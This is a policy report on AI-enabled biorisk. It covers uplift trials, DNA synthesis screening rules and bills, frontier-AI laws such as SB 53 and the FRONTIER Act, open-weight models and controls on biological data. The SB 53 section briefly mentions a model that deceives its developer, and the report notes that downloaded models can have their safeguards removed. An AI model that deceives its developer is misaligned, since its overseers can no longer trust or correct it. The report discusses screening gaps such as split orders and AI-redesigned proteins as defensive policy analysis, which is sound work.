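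Governments have begun to do more of that. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for advanced work of this kind. In autumn 2026 Britain also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. If the two companies pay in full, they will provide two-thirds of the money for a lab that is supposed to make their own models safer.

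### Is laboratory skill still the main obstacle?

Sceptics say that getting information was never the hard part of making a biological weapon. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Abi Olvera describes biology as a trade that people learn by apprenticeship, like plumbing or surgery. Much of what a good experimenter knows is tacit, meaning it comes from practice and is hard to write down. Even moving a small amount of liquid correctly can take a student dozens of attempts. A weapon-maker must also obtain materials and equipment, test the product and find a way to use it, none of which the trial covered. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* also points out that people who want to commit mass murder rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack.

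In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera calculates that if a project has seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the whole project succeeds less than 1% of the time. She concludes that help with a few steps barely matters. That is right if AI helps only with planning, but if it helps a little with every step, the improvements multiply. Raising each step's chance from 50% to 70%, a 1.4-fold improvement, would raise the chance of completing all seven to about 8%, roughly ten times as high. The trial found no such jump over its three core tasks, though it was too small to exclude a substantial improvement.

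SecureBio's scientists reply that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But fewer than one in five completed either of the other core tasks, even with the laboratory and materials provided. The trial also lasted only eight weeks, and a determined person might spend much longer.

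Automation could remove some of the handwork. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found in *ABC-Bench* that every AI agent they tested beat the median human expert at writing code for laboratory robots. In three checks with a real robot, one model's code assembled DNA correctly. In a larger project, OpenAI's GPT-5 helped design more than 36,000 protein-making experiments, which an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks carried out. The project cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%. But people chose the goal, set the limits and improved some of the ingredients, as Buntz (2026) explains in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*.

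For now, automation probably helps trained people more than beginners. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that experts can use AI agents to try far more biological designs than before. The trials above tested whether chatbots help people, and the best-known experiment with AI-designed proteins tested DNA-screening software, so neither measured this danger. No published trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experienced biologists with lab work, even though they need less help to become dangerous. Such a trial would be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define.

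### What lawmakers can infer

A small probability can justify action if the harm is large enough. Before the trial's results came out, the forecasters gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. They lowered this to 0.2% afterwards, but said they would put it at 0.7% if a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. For an outbreak that killed 100,000 people, a rise from 0.3% to 0.7% would mean 400 more expected deaths that year. These estimates are opinions, and they include laboratory accidents. Even so, they are a reason for a government to accept moderate costs to reduce the risk, without waiting for proof that AI has made novices dangerous.

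Not every restriction is justified. A law that cut biologists in general off from AI models would certainly harm medical research to prevent a harm that is uncertain. Controls on physical materials are easier to defend because they make sense whichever side is right about laboratory skill. If sceptics are right that materials are a bottleneck, the controls keep it in place, and they matter even more if AI is making the other steps easier.

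Waiting for a clear result before requiring any safeguards on the models would be a mistake, mainly because it would take too long. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, says the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Developers released four new leading models while it was running. He recommends repeating such trials about twice a year, and building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good ones take months to develop.

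He also points out that this approach depends on being able to reverse a release. If a trial finds dangerous uplift from a model that runs on a company's own servers, the company can tighten its safeguards the same week, but it cannot do so for a model that people have already downloaded. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to ask for stronger evidence of safety before a developer publishes a highly capable model for anyone to download.

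## Can the law stop dangerous DNA from being ordered and made?

A genetic sequence on a computer can't infect anyone until someone makes the DNA. Most laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which receive the sequence online and send back the molecule. Synthesis screening means checking orders for DNA or RNA, and the people who place them, for signs of danger. In November 2026 the United States issued its strictest screening policy so far. It binds only organisations that receive federal money for the life sciences, and Congress has not passed either of the two bills that would cover everyone else.

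### Why many experts would start with the suppliers

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as the key chokepoint, because it is where a digital design becomes physical material. A government can't easily watch everyone who uses an AI model, but a DNA supplier has to process every sequence it makes, so it can check each one. The check works the same way whether the design came from a chatbot, a biological design tool or a published paper.

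Concern about people ordering dangerous DNA is older than today's AI. In 2002, scientists in New York State announced that they had built an infectious virus using its published sequence and DNA anyone could buy. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, recount that a Guardian reporter tested suppliers in 2006 by using an invented company name to order a tiny fragment of a dangerous virus's genome to a house in London. He had taken scientific advice to keep the fragment harmless, but his article showed how little some suppliers checked.

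Even effective screening of DNA orders leaves other ways to obtain a dangerous pathogen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, describes a warning from the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. She supports screening, but also wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals. Someone might also steal a natural pathogen or collect it from the wild. Theft and collection matter less for a new design produced by AI, because no natural or stored sample exists.

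### How a supplier checks an order

The supplier first checks the length of the order. US rules from 2024 covered sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the chemical units that make up DNA, while the new policy starts at 50. A lower threshold catches more dangerous sequences but also causes more false alarms, because short sequences are more likely to resemble something dangerous by chance.

Software then compares the order with "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It checks both the DNA and the proteins it encodes. Dangerous organisms share much of their DNA with harmless relatives, so many suppliers have used a "best match" method, which flags a sequence only if its closest known match belongs to a regulated pathogen or toxin.

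A flagged order is often legitimate. The customer may be developing a vaccine, for example. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry body that five companies founded in 2009, have a human expert review each flagged order and accept it, reject it or ask for further checks on the customer. The supplier compares the customer's name with government lists, confirms that the customer's institution is real, and asks what the DNA is for. Under the US government's 2010 guidance, a buyer with no institution or publications could offer references instead.

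If doubts remain, the supplier can refuse the order and report it to the authorities. The 2010 guidance directed American suppliers to the FBI, which has coordinators for weapons of mass destruction in its field offices. It also recommended keeping screening records for eight years, because prosecutors have that long to bring a case for illegally possessing biological agents. Epstein and colleagues note that companies find reporting difficult because customers expect them to protect commercial secrets.

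### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

The Department of Health and Human Services issued the 2010 guidance, which had no legal force. Most suppliers followed it anyway, according to a 2015 review by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre. The department broadened the guidance in October 2023, explaining in the government's official journal that the pathogens and toxins already regulated were not the only risks (Federal Register, 2023).

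Voluntary rules put careful companies at a disadvantage. In the opinion piece *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, explains that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a rival that skips it may win the sale. He therefore asks Congress for binding rules. He has a commercial interest in making his competitors bear the same cost, but that does not make his account wrong.

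The Biden administration took a first step towards making DNA screening compulsory on 29 April 2024, with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). It told researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers attested to their own compliance. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains that the administration planned to introduce the checks in two stages. From April 2025 suppliers would check sequences of at least 200 nucleotides against lists of regulated agents. From October 2026 they would check from 50 nucleotides, look for dangerous sequences that were not on those lists, and try to detect short orders that together made up something dangerous.

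President Trump withdrew the executive order behind the framework in January 2025. On 5 May he signed another, Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order also sought to extend screening to research without federal money. The replacement came 15 months late, and meanwhile suppliers had to guess which rules would apply. On 2 October, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the framework's second stage was due in eleven days but the government had not issued the promised guidance.

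### What NSTM-6 requires

The White House issued the replacement, known as NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another grantee, may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and desktop synthesisers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days and will be fully in force in October 2027.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains what suppliers must do to be certified. They must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening system verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check who their customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities, and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test screening systems and suppliers by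 trying to get dangerous orders past them. This is a clear improvement on the 2024 framework, under which the government largely took suppliers at their word.

The rules for desktop synthesisers are also stricter. These machines print DNA inside the laboratory, so their users can bypass the mail-order companies. The 2024 framework covered their sale, while NSTM-6 requires the machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. But Gronvall points out that this requirement applies only to new machines. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many older ones already in laboratories.

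The penalties fall mainly on the institutions that receive grants. An institution can lose its funding immediately after a violation and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. A large university could lose far more than it would from an ordinary fine, so it has a strong reason to control what its laboratories buy. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects this to create a lot of work for biosafety officers.

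The policy's success will depend heavily on NIST, which has to write standards and verify screeners within months. But the policy makes the agency's duties "subject to the availability of funding". The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said it was uncertain whether the money would come. A future president could also change the policy without asking Congress.

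### The same order from two buyers

The president's policy covers only recipients of federal money because he can attach conditions to grants but generally needs a statute to impose a new duty on a company that receives no grants. NSTM-6 says only that officials should apply it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders".

Suppose a university laboratory with a federal grant orders a gene of 1,500 nucleotides in November 2027, and part of the gene matches a listed pathogen. The laboratory must order from an Adherent Supplier. The verified screener flags the order and reports it directly to federal authorities. The supplier confirms that the laboratory exists and does this kind of research, asks what the gene is for, and has someone decide whether to fill the order. If the explanation is convincing, the laboratory gets its gene and the supplier keeps the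 record until at least 2035. Ordering from an uncertified supplier would have broken the policy even if the gene were harmless.

Suppose a private buyer with no federal funding places the same order. A supplier that also serves universities may well apply the same checks, since running two systems would be awkward. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns for universal screening, says the policy does not require this. A supplier with only private customers need not screen at all, and the buyer breaks no screening rule by choosing it. Older laws still apply. For example, anyone who makes or possesses the complete genomes of certain viruses needs government permission. A buyer could later be punished under these laws, but they do not require the supplier to screen a shorter piece of DNA before making it.

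*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. NSTM-6 doesn't cover that quarter, which probably accounts for more than a quarter of the risk, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to order through a university's purchasing office. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will start to screen all their customers, and many may do so, but a malicious buyer needs to find only one that doesn't.

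### Two bills for the whole market

The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (Senate bill S. 3741) would cover every company that sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or machines that make it, to people in the United States, whether or not the buyer receives federal funding. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 29 January 2026, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee.

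The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules. It would require suppliers to check sequences and customers. It would also maintain the list of sequences of concern and test suppliers at random with simulated attacks. Universities with a good record could get quicker reviews, and clearly harmless products could be exempt from customer checks. The department would have to update the rules at least every two years, which makes sense because software in this field improves quickly.

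The attorney general could sue violators. A court could order them to stop and award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual or $750,000 against a company. A supplier that failed an audit would first get a grace period to fix the problems. The damages would hurt a small firm but might not worry a large one. A large firm would probably worry more about losing its certified status, because recipients of federal money could then no longer buy from it.

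The House bill, H.R. 10197, is at an early stage. Its sponsors introduced it on 31 August, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Its stated purpose is to secure DNA synthesis in "interstate and foreign commerce", which suggests a wider reach than the Senate bill's. The Senate bill covers only sales to people in the United States. The Nuclear Threat Initiative sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to merge them. It argues that the law should also cover American suppliers' foreign customers, so that firms could not sell abroad without screening.

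A narrower U.S. House bill, the *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), would support the technical work behind screening. All three bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative is already aiming for a combined law early in the next Congress. Bills in the California and New York legislatures would also require screening, though Gammack argues that a patchwork of state rules would be easy to get around.

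Mandatory screening of DNA orders has unusually broad support. On 3 June 2026 researchers, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials published an open letter calling for it, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The signatories included the chief executives of the major AI companies, according to HEAL Security's *Open Letter* (2026), which copies GEN's introduction. The letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, is written on behalf of "builders of AI and biotechnology" and calls for legislation covering both DNA orders and the equipment used to make DNA. Large DNA makers such as Twist and Ginkgo have separately backed legislation. The AI companies give up little by supporting screening, because the DNA suppliers would have to do it. The DNA makers' support is better evidence that the industry can tolerate the rules,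 although large firms may expect to cope more easily than small ones.

### What other governments are doing

Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024 for suppliers and users of synthetic DNA. It covers checks on sequences and customers, with closer scrutiny of riskier orders. Unlike the United States, Britain has not made compliance a condition of government research funding.

The European Commission proposed a law in December 2025 that would apply to every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of their annual worldwide revenue. For a supplier with sales of €300 million, the maximum fine would be €15 million, roughly twenty times the Senate bill's maximum. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027. If it does and Congress still has not passed a law, Europe will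 have binding rules for the whole market before the United States does.

New Zealand's government included mandatory screening of DNA orders in its Gene Technology Bill, but the bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. A bill covering only screening might have passed more easily. China and India have large DNA markets and no national screening policy, although big Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the IGSC and say they screen orders.

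An international technical standard, ISO 20688-2:2024, already describes how to screen DNA orders. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that countries don't have to adopt it. The standard could still save suppliers money if several governments accepted the same certificate.

### Can the software recognise AI-designed proteins?

Most screening software looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences, but AI design tools can produce proteins with different sequences that might do the same thing. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this weakness by a Microsoft-led team that included staff from DNA suppliers. Some AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins passed the software then in use. After the developers improved the software, it caught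 on average about 97% of the designs that the researchers considered most likely to work.

The researchers did all this on computers without making the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the designs that the screening missed would have been harmful. Encouragingly, the developers closed most of the gap, but new design tools could reopen it, and an update helps only if suppliers install it.

A more lasting solution would be to screen sequences by what they do, whatever they look like. In 2010 the US National Academies concluded that scientists could not yet predict from a sequence alone whether it would cause disease. Scientists have made progress since then, and Mehta and Hopkins are encouraged by the results of NIST's work on measuring what screening tools can detect. Under NSTM-6, NIST will maintain both a list of sequences of concern and an algorithm for identifying them, and S. 3741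 would have it develop models that predict function from sequence. Until such methods are reliable, human reviewers will have to judge many uncertain cases, and customer checks will matter more, because a buyer who can disguise a protein may still not have a genuine laboratory.

### Cost, privacy, split orders and foreign suppliers

SecureDNA and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science both offer free screening tools, but suppliers have to pay people to investigate flagged orders, and this cost weighs more heavily as DNA gets cheaper. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite a UK-focused analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and they expect similar results in the United States. They advocate screening, and any such figure depends on a guess about how often it would prevent a very rare disaster. The fact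 that many large suppliers already screen and stay in business is more reliable evidence that screening is affordable. Small suppliers could struggle, which is a reason for governments to subsidise shared tools and technical help.

Customers also worry about privacy, because a DNA order can reveal what drug a company is developing before it has a patent. SecureDNA's system therefore encrypts both the order and the database of dangerous sequences before comparing them, which also prevents anyone from using the database as a catalogue of dangerous sequences. S. 3741 would exempt customer information from public records requests. But no technical measure can fully remove the conflict between privacy and security, because an investigator has to see a flagged order to find out why someone placed it.

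The same conflict arises with split orders, in which a buyer divides a dangerous sequence among several suppliers so that none of them sees the whole. Esvelt considers this a weakness of NSTM-6's 50-nucleotide threshold. A supplier can't solve the problem alone, however good its software, because it doesn't know what its competitors have sold. S. 3741 would create a central system to which suppliers could send information about suspicious orders in a privacy-preserving form. This system is the bill's most valuable addition to NSTM-6. It would also be a target for thieves, so its operator would need very strong security.

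Foreign suppliers are harder to control. American buyers account for about 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins argue that suppliers abroad will adopt US standards to keep those customers. They think US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. This should work with large exporters, but even then political mistrust may get in the way. Idaho Business Review's *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026) reports that a House committee on China asked the heads of the FBI and national intelligence to look again at GenScript, although GenScript helped found the IGSC.

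Market access gives the United States little influence over a supplier that doesn't want American customers. It also might not stop a small foreign firm from ignoring the rules and posting DNA to a private buyer in the United States. S. 3741 would make such a sale illegal, but an American court would have trouble collecting damages from a company with no assets in the country. Customs officers would also struggle to intercept the parcel, because a tube of DNA looks the same whatever its sequence.

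## Which laws restrict the AI models and the biological data behind them?

DNA screening catches a dangerous design only when someone tries to have it made. Other laws apply earlier and cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These laws require a developer to look for catastrophic risks, including the risk that its model helps someone make biological weapons, and to publish how it handles them. The European Union can also order a developer to withdraw a model. California and New York gave their officials no such power, and a federal bill that would create one has not passed. The bills in Congress on biological data mostly aim to make the data easier to use.

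### The pattern these laws share

Most of the laws use the computing power spent on training to define who is covered. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Engineers estimate the total as about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (the pieces of data the model learns from). A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 35 trillion tokens would need about 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold.

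A developer can calculate this figure before training starts, and the threshold spares universities and small firms. But it measures the scale of training, which is only a rough guide to danger. As methods improve, later models can reach the same ability with fewer operations.

Many of the laws also take the developer's size into account. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A Utah bill that failed in 2026 used the same revenue threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

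A covered developer must then assess "catastrophic risk". SB 53, reprinted in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a biological weapon. Both conditions must be met, although the Future of Privacy Forum lists the casualties and the weapons help as separate grounds. The statute excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere. A developer therefore has to assess how much the model adds to what is already on the internet, which the uplift studies also measure.

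The developer publishes a safety framework that explains how it tests for these risks, which results it would consider concerning and how it would respond. It also publishes its findings when it releases a new model, reports serious incidents to the government, and can be fined for breaking the law or its own framework. Under the American state laws, the developer largely decides how much risk is acceptable.

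### When a model turns out to help with biological weapons

| Law | Training operations | Deadline for reporting incidents | Largest fine | Who can stop a release under it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | 15 days | $1 million per violation | Nobody |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, within the EU |
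| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Over 10²⁶ | 72 hours | $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order, otherwise $1 million | Secretary of Commerce |

Suppose a company's tests show, before release, that its new model gives beginners substantial help with a known biological weapon. In California, where SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, the company must do whatever it committed to in its framework and publish a summary of the assessment when it releases the model. If it uses the model internally, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessment of the risks of that use, according to CalMatters. But the test result alone does not count as a "critical safety incident", which generally requires actual injury or a model that deceives its developer, so the deadline in the table would not apply.

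A company may release a model if its own framework permits release with safeguards. It can change a framework it finds too strict if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor vetoed it (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

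The state may also never learn that a company ignored its own results. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement depends on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions". The group campaigns for stronger rules, but its criticism is fair because SB 53 does not require an outside audit. The law protects whistleblowers, but this helps only partly because an employee still has to notice the problem and be willing to report it.

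New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, imposes much the same duties and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The legislature's original version would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. Its main addition is independent audits from 2028, which could reveal that a company had failed to act on a worrying test. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as measures on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, none of which is a power to forbid a release.

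The EU's AI Act goes further. A developer whose general-purpose model passes the lower threshold in the table must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out the details. Companies that sign it agree to assess the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to put a model on the market only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Signing is voluntary and Meta refused, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

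The company in the example would have to reduce the risk before selling the model in Europe. If the Commission disagreed with the company's judgement, it could require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €30 billion would be €900 million, a much stronger reason to obey than California's $1 million.

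### The FRONTIER Act and its evaluators

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July. Every developer that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a framework and hire an auditor every year. Because these additional requirements apply only to developers that meet both financial thresholds, a laboratory with billions from investors but no product to sell would be exempt from them.

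The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need an independent evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes this as a duty to "embed" evaluators, but the bill requires a company to "retain" an organisation for "ongoing assessment". Evaluators would get access on request to unredacted records, staff and systems, but would not have to work inside the company.

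An evaluator would report at least every six months, to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften the findings first. The company would have 14 days to respond to any recommendations, and the evaluator would then have seven days to say whether the response was adequate. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. In the example above, this requirement could bring the model to the government's attention even though, as in California, a test result alone would not be a reportable incident.

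The bill's weak point is the standard evaluators would apply, which treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that speeds up the search for cancer drugs might pass even with a risk of mass death that most people would reject, and nobody can estimate the benefits or the risk with much confidence. The company would also choose and pay its evaluator, much as firms pay their accountants. The bill tries to limit the resulting pressure through conflict-of-interest rules, the threat of losing the licence, and a yearly report by Congress's auditors on how independent the evaluators are.

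The secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it based on new findings. The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could later go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day and, if wilful, lead to up to ten years in prison.

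This section of the bill would also restrain the government, because no federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way. The federal government has already taken similar action without a federal AI law. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. Trump's executive order on AI security, issued the same month, is no substitute for a statute because it provides only for voluntary testing and rules out compulsory licensing.

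Other proposals would give the decision to different bodies. Anthropic's own draft bill, according to CNA, would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model. This would protect companies better against a hostile administration, but it could be slower in an emergency. The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check whether the model could help with biological weapons, among other dangers. A company would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed the deadline. Of these proposals, this one would do most to keep the model in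 the example from reaching the public, as long as the agency had enough staff to finish on time.

None of this is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. Her new version would override only weaker state laws, while the July text would override all state duties in the same areas. The July text also has a practical flaw, since it would displace state laws at once but give developers a year to publish their federal frameworks. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, quoted by Capitol Releases, praised the bill but asked Congress to keep state laws in place until their federal replacements were ready.

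### Biological design tools are too small to count

The thresholds suit chatbots, but biological design tools take far less computing power to train. The largest version of the Arc Institute's Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion units of genetic sequence. By the formula above, that took roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about 2% of the American threshold and 22% of the European one. AlphaFold took far less computing power than Evo 2.

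Lowering the threshold would not be enough, because these laws cover only general-purpose models. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would cover only models that are trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, which probably excludes a tool that only handles DNA. The bill would also let officials raise its threshold but never lower it, although better training methods are likely to make powerful models cheaper to train.

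President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 dealt with this problem by setting a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded it more than twentyfold. The order only required developers to report models above the threshold, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress could bring the idea back, but regulators can't tell from the computing power used to train a model whether it is a tool for designing vaccines or one that is good at making viruses more dangerous. Requiring developers to report models above that level would be reasonable, but requiring licenses would burden many harmless academic projects.

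The laws on frontier developers may still cover part of the danger when a chatbot operates a design tool for its user. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the chatbot's developer must count harm done in combination with other software if its own model materially contributed to that harm. Neither law covers someone who runs the design tool directly.

The federal government's rules on research funding leave much the same gap. In July 2026 the White House stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes biological agents more dangerous. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* quotes the policy as saying that purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, "is not prohibited" unless it involves an "entity of concern". The policy does apply if a proposal includes plans to make or modify the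 agent in a laboratory.

For now, the policy's restriction applies only at the laboratory stage, which makes some sense because most computational biology is harmless. But the researchers might publish the design, or the tool that produced it, and someone without a grant could then try to make the organism. The policy leaves this problem to a new group of officials from several agencies, who will monitor AI in the life sciences and can recommend rules later.

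### Nobody can recall a published model

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numerical parameters that make the model work, for anyone to download. Outsiders can then study the model, adapt it and run it without sending confidential data to a company. They can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor what they do or take the copies back.

The FRONTIER Act covers open release, but it could do little once the weights are public. Publishing the weights of an existing model would count as a substantial change that requires a new risk assessment. An emergency order would cover altered versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted in concert with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the model could lawfully keep using it. Similarly, the European Commission can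 order a recall but can't erase copies on private computers.

The last practical chance to prevent misuse is therefore before publication, and in California and New York the developer decides whether to release a model. A general ban on open release would sacrifice useful research to stop a few dangerous models. A better rule would require independent tests for biological risk before a developer published the weights of a highly capable model, and would allow the release unless the tests found that the model would substantially help someone make a biological weapon. The rule would not bind developers in countries that did not adopt it. A separate House bill would keep Chinese open-weight models off US government devices, according to MeriTalk, but anyone else could still download them.

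Developers can also make a model less dangerous by limiting its training data. The Arc Institute left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from Evo 2's. This protection is weaker if other people can easily obtain the missing data and train the model further, so some researchers want to control the data as well.

### The data bills are mainly about better data

OpenAI endorsed three biological data bills in September 2026 and said they would help prevent AI from accelerating the threat of biological weapons, according to The Straits Times. The official descriptions of two of the bills suggest that those two do not impose restrictions.

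The U.S. House's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026) would require the Department of Energy to set up "a centralized resource for access to data to facilitate biological research", including research with AI. NSCEB's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), a fact sheet from the congressional commission on biotechnology, describes this resource as a single point of entry to high-quality data. Senators introduced a matching bill on 11 June.

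The AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write definitions and standards so that "certain biological datasets are ready for use in artificial intelligence models", according to Congress Docket's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026). Congress Docket shows no action on the bill since the Senate sent it to committee on 12 March.

Both bills would make it easier to train good biological models. They could improve safety indirectly, because better data might lead to faster vaccines or more accurate DNA screening. But the same data could improve tools that someone might misuse, and neither bill's stated purpose includes limiting what developers may train or release. NSCEB's *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* presents the Web of Biological Data Act as part of a drive for American innovation,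 along with a bill to sequence the genomes of plants, animals and microbes on public land.

The third bill is the SCALE Biology Act. The Straits Times does not describe any of its provisions, and OpenAI's endorsement is not enough reason to count it as a restriction.

### Should the most dangerous data have a lock on it?

In February 2026, a group of researchers writing in the journal *Science* proposed a more direct control, which would sort biological data into "biosecurity data levels" modelled on laboratory safety levels. The great majority of data would stay open to everyone. The highest levels would cover a small amount of new data from which a model could learn what makes a pathogen more dangerous. Approved researchers would work with this data on secure computers.

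This approach has an advantage over compute thresholds because it could limit what both small design tools and large chatbots learn. It would also take effect before anyone published a model. The Web of Biological Data could even help, since a government can check users more easily at one access point than at hundreds of separate databases.

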